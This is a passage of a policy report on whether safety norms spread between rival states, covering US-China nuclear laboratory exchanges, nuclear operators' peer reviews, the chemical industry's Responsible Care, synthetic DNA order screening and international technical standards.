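The programme was small and tightly controlled. Prindle (1998) explains in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that each side paid its own costs, whereas American money supported the work in the Russian programme. At its peak, the programme with China paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. A group of officials from the White House and several agencies approved every topic. Counterintelligence staff briefed travellers before each trip and questioned them afterwards, and American delegations brought their own interpreters and spoke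 only English.

Hecker thought the Americans lost their close ties with the Chinese weapons designers because of these controls. Yang had advised him that he could come as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing", but the American bureaucracy thoroughly mixed the two roles.

Some Chinese institutes were just as cautious. In 1996 the Americans proposed comparing seismic signals from mines in both countries to help distinguish mining blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might help someone work out the size of its past tests.

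The main achievement was a demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in July 1998. The two sides equipped a vault of nuclear material with a system to protect and count it. China supplied the vault, the material and the instruments that measure material without opening its container. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and accounting software. The laboratories published a bilingual primer to accompany the demonstration.

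Late in 1998 a joint committee planned to apply one of the techniques at a Chinese fuel plant. It also planned work on detecting nuclear tests with the institute that had refused the seismic experiment two years earlier, but neither plan was carried out.

### The Cox report

In June 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October the committee widened its inquiry to include the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a man had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with a Chinese document containing classified details of the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead.

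The House Select Committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved the *Cox Report* (1999). It accused China of stealing design information on the most advanced American warheads and suggested that the laboratory exchanges had helped. Some of its conclusions became public in January 1999. *The New York Times* then reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there, before a declassified version of the report came out in May. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement and later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

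Johnston and colleagues disputed much of the report. They complained that it didn't separate what China might have stolen from what it had learned from public sources or worked out for itself. They found nothing in it that traced any Chinese weapon to an American source or showed that the laboratory programme had passed on secrets. Only 35 of its roughly 900 pages dealt with nuclear weapons, and it wrongly stated that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objected that the report listed alleged losses without weighing them against what Americans had gained.

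These critics had interests too. Marco Di Capua, who wrote the chapter defending the laboratory programme, worked on China at one of the laboratories and had co-written the bilingual primer. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the head of the CIA, is therefore a better guide. It concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also pointed out that scientific contacts could benefit safety.

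There was espionage, but nobody has shown that it happened through the exchanges. The programme ended anyway. Chinese agencies began cancelling activities in February 1999, and Beijing then broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories.

Hecker tried to restart the programme in 2004, but it never resumed. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's weapons programme, wanted a letter from Washington stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Hu told Hecker that many Chinese people had believed the Cox report and now thought their nuclear pioneers had copied others' work. This had hurt him and Qian personally.

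The academy dialogue continued, with weapons scientists still attending. It had no laboratory visits to defend and no government programme that Congress could attack.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops people from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, mainly because it worried that someone might seize its weapons in Europe. The earliest were little more than combination locks, but later versions are electronic and can disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

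A country benefits when its rival's weapons have such locks, because without them a rogue officer or a thief could start a war that neither government wants. But designers build the lock into the parts that set off the explosion, so that no one can send the firing signal around it. A full explanation of why the lock is hard to bypass would therefore reveal how those parts fit together, and might help the rival defeat American locks. The recipient would also have to wonder whether an American-designed lock had a secret way in. Some strategists also worry that a country with reliable locks will feel safer spreading its weapons around and keeping them ready to fire.

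Chinese specialists asked Agnew for help with these locks during his visit to Lop Nur. He took the request to Washington, where energy officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. That reason looks weak, because the treaty's ban on helping others make nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and the treaty recognises China as an existing one. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

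By 1994 Los Alamos had reason to think that Chinese warheads lacked other protections. They seemed to contain ordinary explosives, which an accident can set off more easily than newer kinds, and their design apparently did not rule out a nuclear explosion if one did. Chinese scientists had hinted that they wanted to discuss weapons safety, and Hecker recommended doing so, but the State Department limited the programme to other subjects. Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia might already have helped China with locks.

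The United States had been more open with the Soviet Union. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to install its own. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States shares safety technology with some rivals and not others, comparing its dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Russia after the Cold War, and Pakistan.

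Ding argues that what it takes to share a technology depends on how complex it is. A rival can copy a simple device once it knows the basic idea, so a speech may be enough. A complex one requires practical know-how that people learn by working together, and the experts must also judge how much they can explain without giving away secrets. He finds that sharing complex technology works only when scientists on both sides already trust each other from repeated contact. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons scientists had more of this trust than American and Chinese ones did.

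The Chinese case fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one, that Washington restricted the contacts and refused to share the locks because it distrusted China. In that case, more meetings between scientists would have changed little. Russia was also poor and in disorder, which made helping it more urgent and less threatening. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust among scientists from that of trust between governments.

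RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the locks. It agrees that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, but argues that discussing procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents is safer than sharing technical methods that might also make Chinese AI more capable.

### Did China guard its nuclear material better as a result?

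The evidence of influence is strongest for China's civilian nuclear institutes. In 1984 China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and American laboratories then began training Chinese specialists. By July 1994 five of them had completed long stays in the United States. According to Hecker, they laid the foundation for China's system of accounting for nuclear material and applied it first at the country's two nuclear power plants.

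Civilian cooperation resumed a few years after the Cox report. American and Chinese specialists held another demonstration in 2005, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they improved security at eleven facilities holding radioactive material. In 2016 the two countries opened the training centre outside Beijing where NTI and its Chinese partners still hold their dialogue.

Hecker says his Chinese colleagues at first dismissed nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and that it took several visits and workshops to convince them otherwise. But he also recalls Hu being keen to work on terrorist threats to the Olympics as early as January 2004, so some Chinese experts evidently needed no convincing. The attacks of September 2001 and the prospect of hosting the Games would have pushed China toward taking the threat seriously even without these contacts.

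China was also required to keep track of civilian nuclear material by its obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency and, after 1992, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those obligations explain why it wanted an accounting system, but American training and equipment probably explain why it had a good one sooner. This counts as passing on a safety norm, though it happened more through tools and training than by changing minds.

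Much less is known about the military sites, which were Hecker's original worry. He writes in one place that the Americans are "not sure" how much the weapons complex adopted, and in another that the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first statement is easier to accept, because the Americans lost direct contact with that complex in 1999. He says, though, that the weapons laboratory could learn from China's own civilian institute.

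Export controls are a weaker case. In August 1997 American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how they help their government decide which nuclear technology to restrict. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, so the workshop came too late to shape them. Official talks on export controls were already under way, and the US government had made better controls a condition for selling China reactors. The workshop may still have helped with enforcement. Prindle reports that a Chinese participant left wanting his laboratory to advise the government as American laboratories did.

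Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories, by comparison, began working together in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020. Hecker's review of Russian sources found plenty of science relevant to weapons but little about security or safeguards. Scientists may meet for decades without passing on safety norms if neither side puts them on the agenda.

The Americans may also have taught China more than they intended. Hecker believes Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories recruit people, test computer models and combine basic science with weapons work. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines. Hecker still thinks the cooperation was right, but his account is a better argument against it than most of those in the Cox report.

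### Why did China sign the test ban?

In September 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty had allowed. This was a large concession because China had carried out only about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. Hecker considers that small number of tests the main limit on China's warhead designs today.

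The laboratory programme cannot have caused China's decision to sign. In March 1994, before the programme existed, a vice-president of the Chinese weapons laboratory, Du Xiangwan, told Hecker that China would sign after a few more tests. One of these tests took place in October 1994 while Hecker's delegation was visiting the laboratory, though he didn't know it at the time. The last was on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before China signed. According to a recent history by Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, this final series gave China smaller, lighter and safer warheads.

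Finishing those tests allowed China to sign, but it could have kept testing. Diplomatic pressure probably explains more of the decision. In 1995 the nuclear powers had promised a test ban by the following year, as part of the deal that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. After France ended its tests in January 1996, China was the only one of the five still testing.

The older unofficial contacts may have had a smaller effect. Medeiros (2001) writes that American and Chinese positions appeared irreconcilable when negotiations began in 1994. The two sides disagreed about the treaty's scope, an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and how to check compliance. China had never helped negotiate a nuclear arms control treaty and had few specialists in the subject. Du had represented China at Pugwash seminars in Beijing and knew Panofsky and von Hippel. In 1996 he published a book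 on the science of arms control, which Johnston and colleagues suspect was meant to prepare China's negotiators. Contact with foreigners probably made those negotiators better informed, but no available document shows that it changed a Chinese position.

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly carrying out very small tests, an accusation Hecker treats as unconfirmed.

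### The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

A more recent project started with a Chinese proposal. Scholars at Tianjin University wrote a model code of conduct for biologists, and China and Pakistan submitted it to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016, according to *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* by the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. Slides by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023), an American university centre, list a 2018 workshop in Tianjin and an existing code for chemists among the project's other inspirations.

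Tianjin University, the American centre and the Partnership then revised the code together in early 2021, when Washington and Beijing were quarrelling bitterly over the origins of Covid-19. They produced ten principles on matters such as ethics, respect for the law and responsible research. An office of the US State Department paid for the American centre's part, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*.

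China's government promoted the guidelines energetically. In September 2021 it joined Pakistan in urging more than 180 countries to adopt them (Arms Control Association, *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*). Later that month its ambassador sent the text to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021).

A text from two universities reached official forums within months, but that speed is weak evidence that Americans influenced China. Beijing had backed a code for years before the Americans became involved. The Americans may have improved the wording, and their names made it easier for China to present the code as international. A code also suited a government that wanted to look responsible without accepting inspections, because it sets standards for scientists' conduct without giving anyone the right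 to check it.

Other states have been slow to adopt the guidelines. The chemists' code had the support of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty, but the biological weapons convention has only a small support office. The convention's members did not adopt the guidelines at their review conference in late 2022, and they remain voluntary.

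## Have industry safety associations changed conduct in rival states?

The Tianjin guidelines set voluntary standards of conduct for individual scientists but give nobody the right to check compliance. Companies can go further by inspecting each other's plants, sharing accident reports and expelling a firm that neglects safety. Nuclear plant operators, chemical manufacturers and makers of synthetic DNA have all formed associations to do some of this, with members in countries that distrust each other. The associations differ most in how they treat members that ignore the rules.

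### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Within the year, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experienced staff to examine each plant, grades the plant and shows the grades to the heads of the other companies. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all the companies.

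To illustrate the strength of this motive, suppose that a company and 100 others each run a 1 in 1,000 risk of a serious accident every year. The chance that at least one of the others has an accident is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent, nearly a hundred times the company's own risk. If inspections halve everyone's risk, almost all the benefit to that company comes from inspections of the others. It therefore has good reason to let inspectors in if that is a condition of having the others inspected.

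INPO also had a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of the chemical industry, notes that INPO twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which in one case then ordered a shutdown.

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 persuaded nuclear operators outside the United States that they needed an association like the American industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). On 15 May 1989 nearly all of the world's 150 or so operators, from 31 countries, met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us," said Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's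 state electricity company. Soviet operators joined from the start, and one of the four regional centres was in Moscow. Many of WANO's programmes, including its inspections, followed INPO's, as World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* explains, but no international regulator backed them.

### From invitation to confidential report

WANO's main tool is the peer review, which began with a pilot programme of voluntary reviews in 1991, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A plant invites a team of perhaps twenty people from other companies and sends them documents in advance. The team then spends two or three weeks on site, where it watches control-room operators and maintenance crews, interviews staff and compares what it sees with WANO's written standards. It puts each problem to the plant's staff, who can correct mistakes of fact, and presents its conclusions to the managers before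 leaving. The final report goes to the operator and stays confidential. WANO's *Peer review* describes it as a list of strengths and areas for improvement.

Since the 2010s, WANO has also given each plant a numerical rating that compares its safety with that of other plants worldwide (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). Only the operator's chief executive receives the rating. Peter Prozesky, who ran WANO, told EPRI Journal (2017) that he would like chief executives to discuss their ratings with each other. American operators had been using such discussions to embarrass each other for decades.

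Members must also report accidents and near misses to each other, so a plant in China can learn about a faulty valve in Russia before its own valve fails. These reports are useful even to a member that doesn't care what the others think of it.

### Did Soviet-designed and Chinese plants become safer?

WANO did gain access. By 2003 it had carried out its 200th peer review, at the South Ukraine plant, which has Soviet-designed reactors, and its new president was Oleg Saraev, the head of Russia's nuclear operator (WANO 2003). The reviews probably improved everyday habits such as following written procedures and reporting small faults, because the review teams watch for these. But the reports are secret, so outsiders can't compare a plant before and after its review.

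The largest known improvements had other causes. Soviet engineers began modifying the Chernobyl type of reactor soon after the accident, before WANO existed. They made its control rods drop faster and changed the fuel and core so that a loss of cooling water would cause a less dangerous surge in power. In the 1990s Western governments paid for new equipment at many Soviet-designed plants. The European Union made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agree to close their oldest reactors as a condition of joining. Governments had also agreed in September 1986, through the International Atomic Energy Agency, to notify each other of accidents that might send radioactive material across borders.

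In China, WANO has concentrated on reviewing new reactors before they start up, when managers can still change training and procedures without stopping production. Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past* reports that WANO based a specialist team for pre-startup reviews in Hong Kong, and that most of these reviews were in China.

China's lack of a major reactor accident is weak evidence that WANO has improved safety there. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactors in very roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and China has accumulated about 700 reactor-years. At the historical rate, a country with average safety would expect to lose 0.175 reactors (700 × 5 ÷ 20,000) over that many reactor-years and would have about an 84 percent chance of losing none. Chinese operators also learned from the French, Russian, Canadian and American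 firms that sold them reactors, and they must satisfy a national regulator. WANO may well have helped, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

### What Fukushima exposed

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Its owner, Tokyo Electric, belonged to WANO. The sea wall was too low and the backup generators were in places that flooded. WANO's reviews had looked mainly at how people ran a plant and largely left its design to owners and regulators, so a team could have approved of how the plant was run without asking about the sea wall. Reviews also took place only about once every six years.

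Members met in Shenzhen that October and agreed that reviews should also cover emergency planning, severe accidents and some design issues. WANO then shortened the interval between reviews to four years, with a follow-up visit after two. It also began to review head offices, because plant managers cannot fix problems that the owner refuses to fund.

Japanese operators had worked with INPO for years without giving their own national body comparable power. In 2012, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, the industry announced a new body modelled on INPO, with more authority than the old one. The Japanese already knew INPO's design through this contact, but they adopted it fully only after an accident. If an American ally adopted the stronger norm only after a disaster, a rival is unlikely to adopt it more readily.

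WANO's other weakness is secrecy. Operators speak more frankly when they know that journalists and prosecutors won't read what they say, but the public then can't verify the benefits. Even companies planning their first reactor can't see WANO's database on pre-startup reviews until they join, according to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025).

Engineers in rival countries can keep exchanging fault reports through a war, but WANO had no influence over the Russian army, which occupied the closed Chernobyl plant in February 2022 and seized the working plant at Zaporizhzhia a week later. Staff from Russia's state nuclear company, whose operating arm belongs to WANO, then helped to run the Zaporizhzhia plant. Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) reports that the Chernobyl plant moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre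 that July, after 33 years. WANO survived, and its *Our history* lists more than 125 members with over 460 reactors.

### Responsible Care and the problem of bad members

The chemical industry also organised itself after a disaster. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans viewed chemical companies favourably. Nash, who studies trade associations, observes that they impose environmental codes only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

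The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but decided how much. Each year it graded its own progress and sent in the assessment, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so.

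King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the US government's register of toxic emissions, which covered companies inside and outside the association, and followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms took part in Responsible Care. These participants were large and owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so the researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by its danger. If *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that a plant released and *R* is the size of spill that federal law requires a company to report, the plant's total is

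*E* = sum of (*e* ÷ *R*) over all the chemicals.

*R* ranges from 1 pound for the most dangerous substances to 5,000 pounds for the least dangerous. The researchers predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and what it made, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This let them compare large and small paint factories fairly.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. That gap disappeared in a stricter test that allowed for lasting differences between companies, but the test relied on firms joining or leaving, and few did after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

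The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. An association that published only its members' figures could have presented this drop as a great success, but the comparison with non-members showed otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that members may have looked worse partly because they reported their emissions more honestly.

In a club without penalties, poor performers may join because membership makes them look respectable (adverse selection), and members may relax once outsiders stop watching them (moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both problems. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a report for an Australian research council, had already identified similar weaknesses in the programme.

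Economists later matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme and found that membership raised weighted pollution by about 16 percent, but that members had far fewer accidents. The results probably differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, even without penalties an association can spread practices that protect the companies using them, but it will struggle to spread ones that mainly protect others.

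The industry responded to criticism. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

We can learn little about rival states from this. Responsible Care spread to dozens of countries, but *Voluntary Codes* points out that in many of them a company could belong to the national association without adopting it. King and Lenox could do their study only because American law made companies publish their emissions, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. A foreign government that does not require such disclosure can keep outsiders from finding out whether its companies comply.

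### How a company screens an order for DNA

Laboratories routinely buy DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence of genetic letters they want made. In 2002 American scientists showed they could build live poliovirus from bought fragments and a published sequence. Four years later a reporter for *The Guardian* had a harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

Some suppliers of synthetic genes were already screening their orders, but they disagreed about how much to spend on it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what *Nature* called a "standards war". In 2009 two of the largest firms proposed a cheap automatic check against a continually updated list of dangerous sequences, without human review. Critics said this was weaker than what many suppliers already did, and the two firms withdrew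 the proposal within months. That November they joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which required human review. GEN reported that the five firms made about 80 percent of the world's synthetic genes.

GenScript, an American-registered company with its main laboratories in Nanjing, was one of the founders. Its marketing chief said in the founding statement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, that "we have drafted" the common rules. Because GenScript helped write the norm, it is a poor example of a norm passing from American firms to a Chinese one. BGI and Tsingke, two large Chinese suppliers that joined later, are better candidates.

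A member first checks the customer's identity and looks for the name on government blacklists. Software then compares the ordered DNA with a database of regulated pathogens and with public collections of known genes. It also translates the DNA into the proteins it would produce, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the software finds a worrying match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, ask more questions or refuse it. A customer who wants part of a dangerous pathogen must show a legitimate use. Members keep their records for eight years.

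The current protocol, version 3.0, dates from September 2024. It agrees in five areas with British and American government documents and an international standard, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (2026). All of them call for extra checks on orders for dangerous sequences, proof of identity from every customer, proof that buyers of dangerous sequences are legitimate, proof of the intended use, and attention to sales through intermediaries.

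Consortium members face few checks. Each of the 23 members in 2022 had shown before joining that it could screen orders, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that nobody was required to test them again. In an experiment made public in 2024, MIT researchers, with the FBI's agreement, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six, including consortium members, sent the fragments. An attacker would still have needed the skill to assemble and grow the virus, but screening was supposed to stop the order before that point.

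Part of the problem is technical. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The software's makers then issued a fix that caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a shared set of sequences that a consortium working group built to test how accurately companies screen.

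Suppliers outside the consortium may not screen at all, and a customer whom one company refuses can try another. American companies want legal protection before they warn competitors about a suspicious customer, as *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) argues in detail. Warnings between American and Chinese companies are harder still. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen and 90 percent will catch dangerous orders in realistic tests, so the industry has probably not met those targets yet.

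### Which governments turned screening into a rule?

The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Officials had been working on it since 2007, so the consortium's launch did not prompt it, even though the draft appeared eight days after the launch. Epstein and colleagues found clearer evidence of influence in the government's 2023 guidance. The consortium's 2017 protocol had limited sales of dangerous sequences to "bona fide" laboratories, and the 2023 guidance used the same term. The consortium also had the eight-year rule for records before the government did, but officials took the period from a legal time limit on prosecutions. The government influenced industry too, as the 2017 protocol was partly meant to help companies follow the 2010 guidance.

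On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening compulsory for part of the market. By October 2027 anyone with federal funding for life sciences research will have to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the government's standards agency will test both the screening software and the suppliers. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories, which do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026), can still buy from any supplier.

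Large American suppliers have backed a law requiring screening across the whole market. Their interest happens to coincide with the public's, because they already pay to screen voluntarily and the expense has become high enough that they want competitors to have to screen too.

Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. China has no national screening guidance, and Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count it as the largest market without any, even though BGI and Tsingke attest that they follow the consortium's rules. China's 2020 biosecurity law appears to cover synthetic genes, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), but it doesn't tell suppliers how to check an order. Beijing showed interest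 in biosecurity norms by promoting the Tianjin code for scientists around the world during the same years, but it has not turned its own companies' screening practice into a rule.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) told Chinese readers about the new American policy on synthetic DNA within a week. It included Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy's view that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Such press coverage could reach Chinese officials without any consortium.

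### When does self-regulation work?

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King says successful programmes have three features: pressure from campaigners or a threat of government regulation, impartial checks, and a forum where members can change the rules. The nuclear case suggests a fourth, a shared danger large enough that members want the checks.

| | WANO | Responsible Care, as King and Lenox studied it | Gene synthesis consortium |
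|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | An accident anywhere can turn the public against every plant | The public blames the whole industry | An attack using bought DNA would hurt every supplier, but none has happened |
| Checks | Visits by outside teams about every four years | Companies grade themselves | A test on joining, with no required retest |
| Sanctions | Pressure from other chief executives | Expulsion, which the association never used | Loss of membership and of some customers |
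| State backing | National regulators of varying strength | None for the code itself | American purchasing rules, in full force from October 2027 |
| Effect on companies in rival states | Wide access and probably better habits, though the evidence is secret | Unknown | Leading Chinese suppliers say they screen |
| Effect on rival governments | No clear case | No clear case | None visible in China |

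Three associations are too few to show which feature matters most, and the features occur together. Nuclear operators face the greatest shared danger, but they also have the strictest regulators and seldom compete for customers across borders. The DNA suppliers compete directly on price, and screening raises their costs.

Companies and government are also not fully separate in the relevant countries. China's nuclear operators are state-owned, as the Soviet ones were. When such an operator adopts a better procedure, part of the state has changed its conduct, even if no law has changed and no minister knows about it. This may be the most an association can do by itself, but it may be enough to prevent accidents.

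The DNA consortium's norm could spread to China through access to the American market, a route that WANO's norm never had. American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell there. That estimate assumes that the market stays open and that rules cover all of it, but Congress has not passed such rules, and Washington has already placed several BGI companies on its export blacklist.

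The new policy also requires certified suppliers to report suspicious orders that they cannot resolve, and the screening software's operators to report flagged orders to American authorities such as the FBI. A 2021 Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without Beijing's permission. A supplier in Shenzhen could therefore adopt every technical part of the American norm and still need its own government's consent to sell DNA to a federally funded laboratory in Boston.

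## Do international technical standards change what governments do?

The DNA suppliers wrote their screening rules themselves. Engineers from rival countries also write rules together in two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their standards range from shipping containers to computer security. Each country has one member body. The American member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit, while the Chinese member is a government agency, so a Chinese vote is more likely than an American one to express government policy.

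### How a draft becomes a standard

A member proposes a topic, and the project starts if enough other members support it and offer experts. Those experts form a working group and write a draft. The national bodies collect comments on it from companies, universities and ministries at home, and the working group has to deal with each comment. After one or more rounds, the members vote on a nearly final text. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, ignoring abstentions. ISO and IEC then publish it. The process often takes about three years.

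The voting rules make it hard for one country to control the outcome. Early slides by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint committee on AI, list 22 participating members, including China, the United States and Russia. If all 22 voted and nobody else did, six votes against would stop a standard, so the United States or China would need five allies to block one and many more to pass one.

### How a voluntary document gains force

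ISO standards are voluntary, but a national body can adopt one as a national standard, and a government can then write it into law. China marks its mandatory standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. Governments can also buy only from companies that comply, as the United States now plans to do with synthetic DNA. Private buyers often ask for a certificate, which an independent auditor issues after checking the company against the standard.

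Trade law also puts some pressure on governments to follow international standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires its members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Following a standard also makes a government's rule easier to defend if another member complains that it blocks trade. But national security counts as a legitimate aim, and governments could justify many AI rules that way.

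### China's wireless security standard

Early Wi-Fi had weak encryption. By 2003 the IEEE, a US-based engineering institute, was drafting a replacement called 802.11i. China announced a rival standard, WAPI, and said that wireless devices sold in the country would have to support it from June 2004. In a case study for a 2004 conference, ANSI said China had disclosed the encryption algorithm only to selected domestic manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE. Foreign companies would have had to partner with one of eleven Chinese companies, according to Ellinger (2006).

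The American industry called this unacceptable. Internet News' *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* reports that the industry's trade association asked China to work towards a single global standard instead. The US government took up the complaint, and in April 2004 China postponed the rule indefinitely.

China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC. China Daily (2005) reports that a working group refused to discuss WAPI and 802.11i together and asked delegates to vote on 802.11i. The Chinese side blamed this on "international monopoly forces". In March 2006 the members approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. Redmond Channel Partner's *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle* (2006) reports that China asked ISO to cancel the result and accused the IEEE of conspiracy, insults and threats. In June the Chinese delegates walked out of the meeting ISO had arranged to hear their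 appeal, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

Beijing continued to back WAPI after losing the vote. InformationWeek reported that the information industry ministry had renewed its support as voting was ending. From 2009, Chinese regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and foreign manufacturers added it to the phones they sold in China.

The timing suggests that trade pressure changed Chinese policy in 2004 and that the committee's 2006 decision changed very little. The international process did give the Americans a more respectable argument, because they could ask China to follow a common procedure rather than adopt an American product. WAPI was also a contest over market share, so a safety rule that favors neither side's companies might spread more easily.

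### When export controls disrupted standards work

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to send it technology covered by export controls. Engineers who write a standard have to show each other technical proposals. Huawei could keep making its own, but an American who explained a design in a meeting with Huawei staff risked breaking the law. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Permits Sharing of Controlled Technology with Huawei* (2020) notes that the listing made it difficult for American companies to contribute to important standards.

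The department spent five years fixing this. The law firm Wiley lists the steps in *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024). The department first issued a temporary licence for some work on 5G mobile standards. In June 2020 it let companies release low-level technology to Huawei in standards bodies without a licence. It went further in a September 2022 rule, which gave commenters "virtually everything" they wanted, according to Gesmer Updegrove, a law firm that had asked for changes. In July 2024 it stopped applying the export rules to certain technology and software that companies release for standards work.

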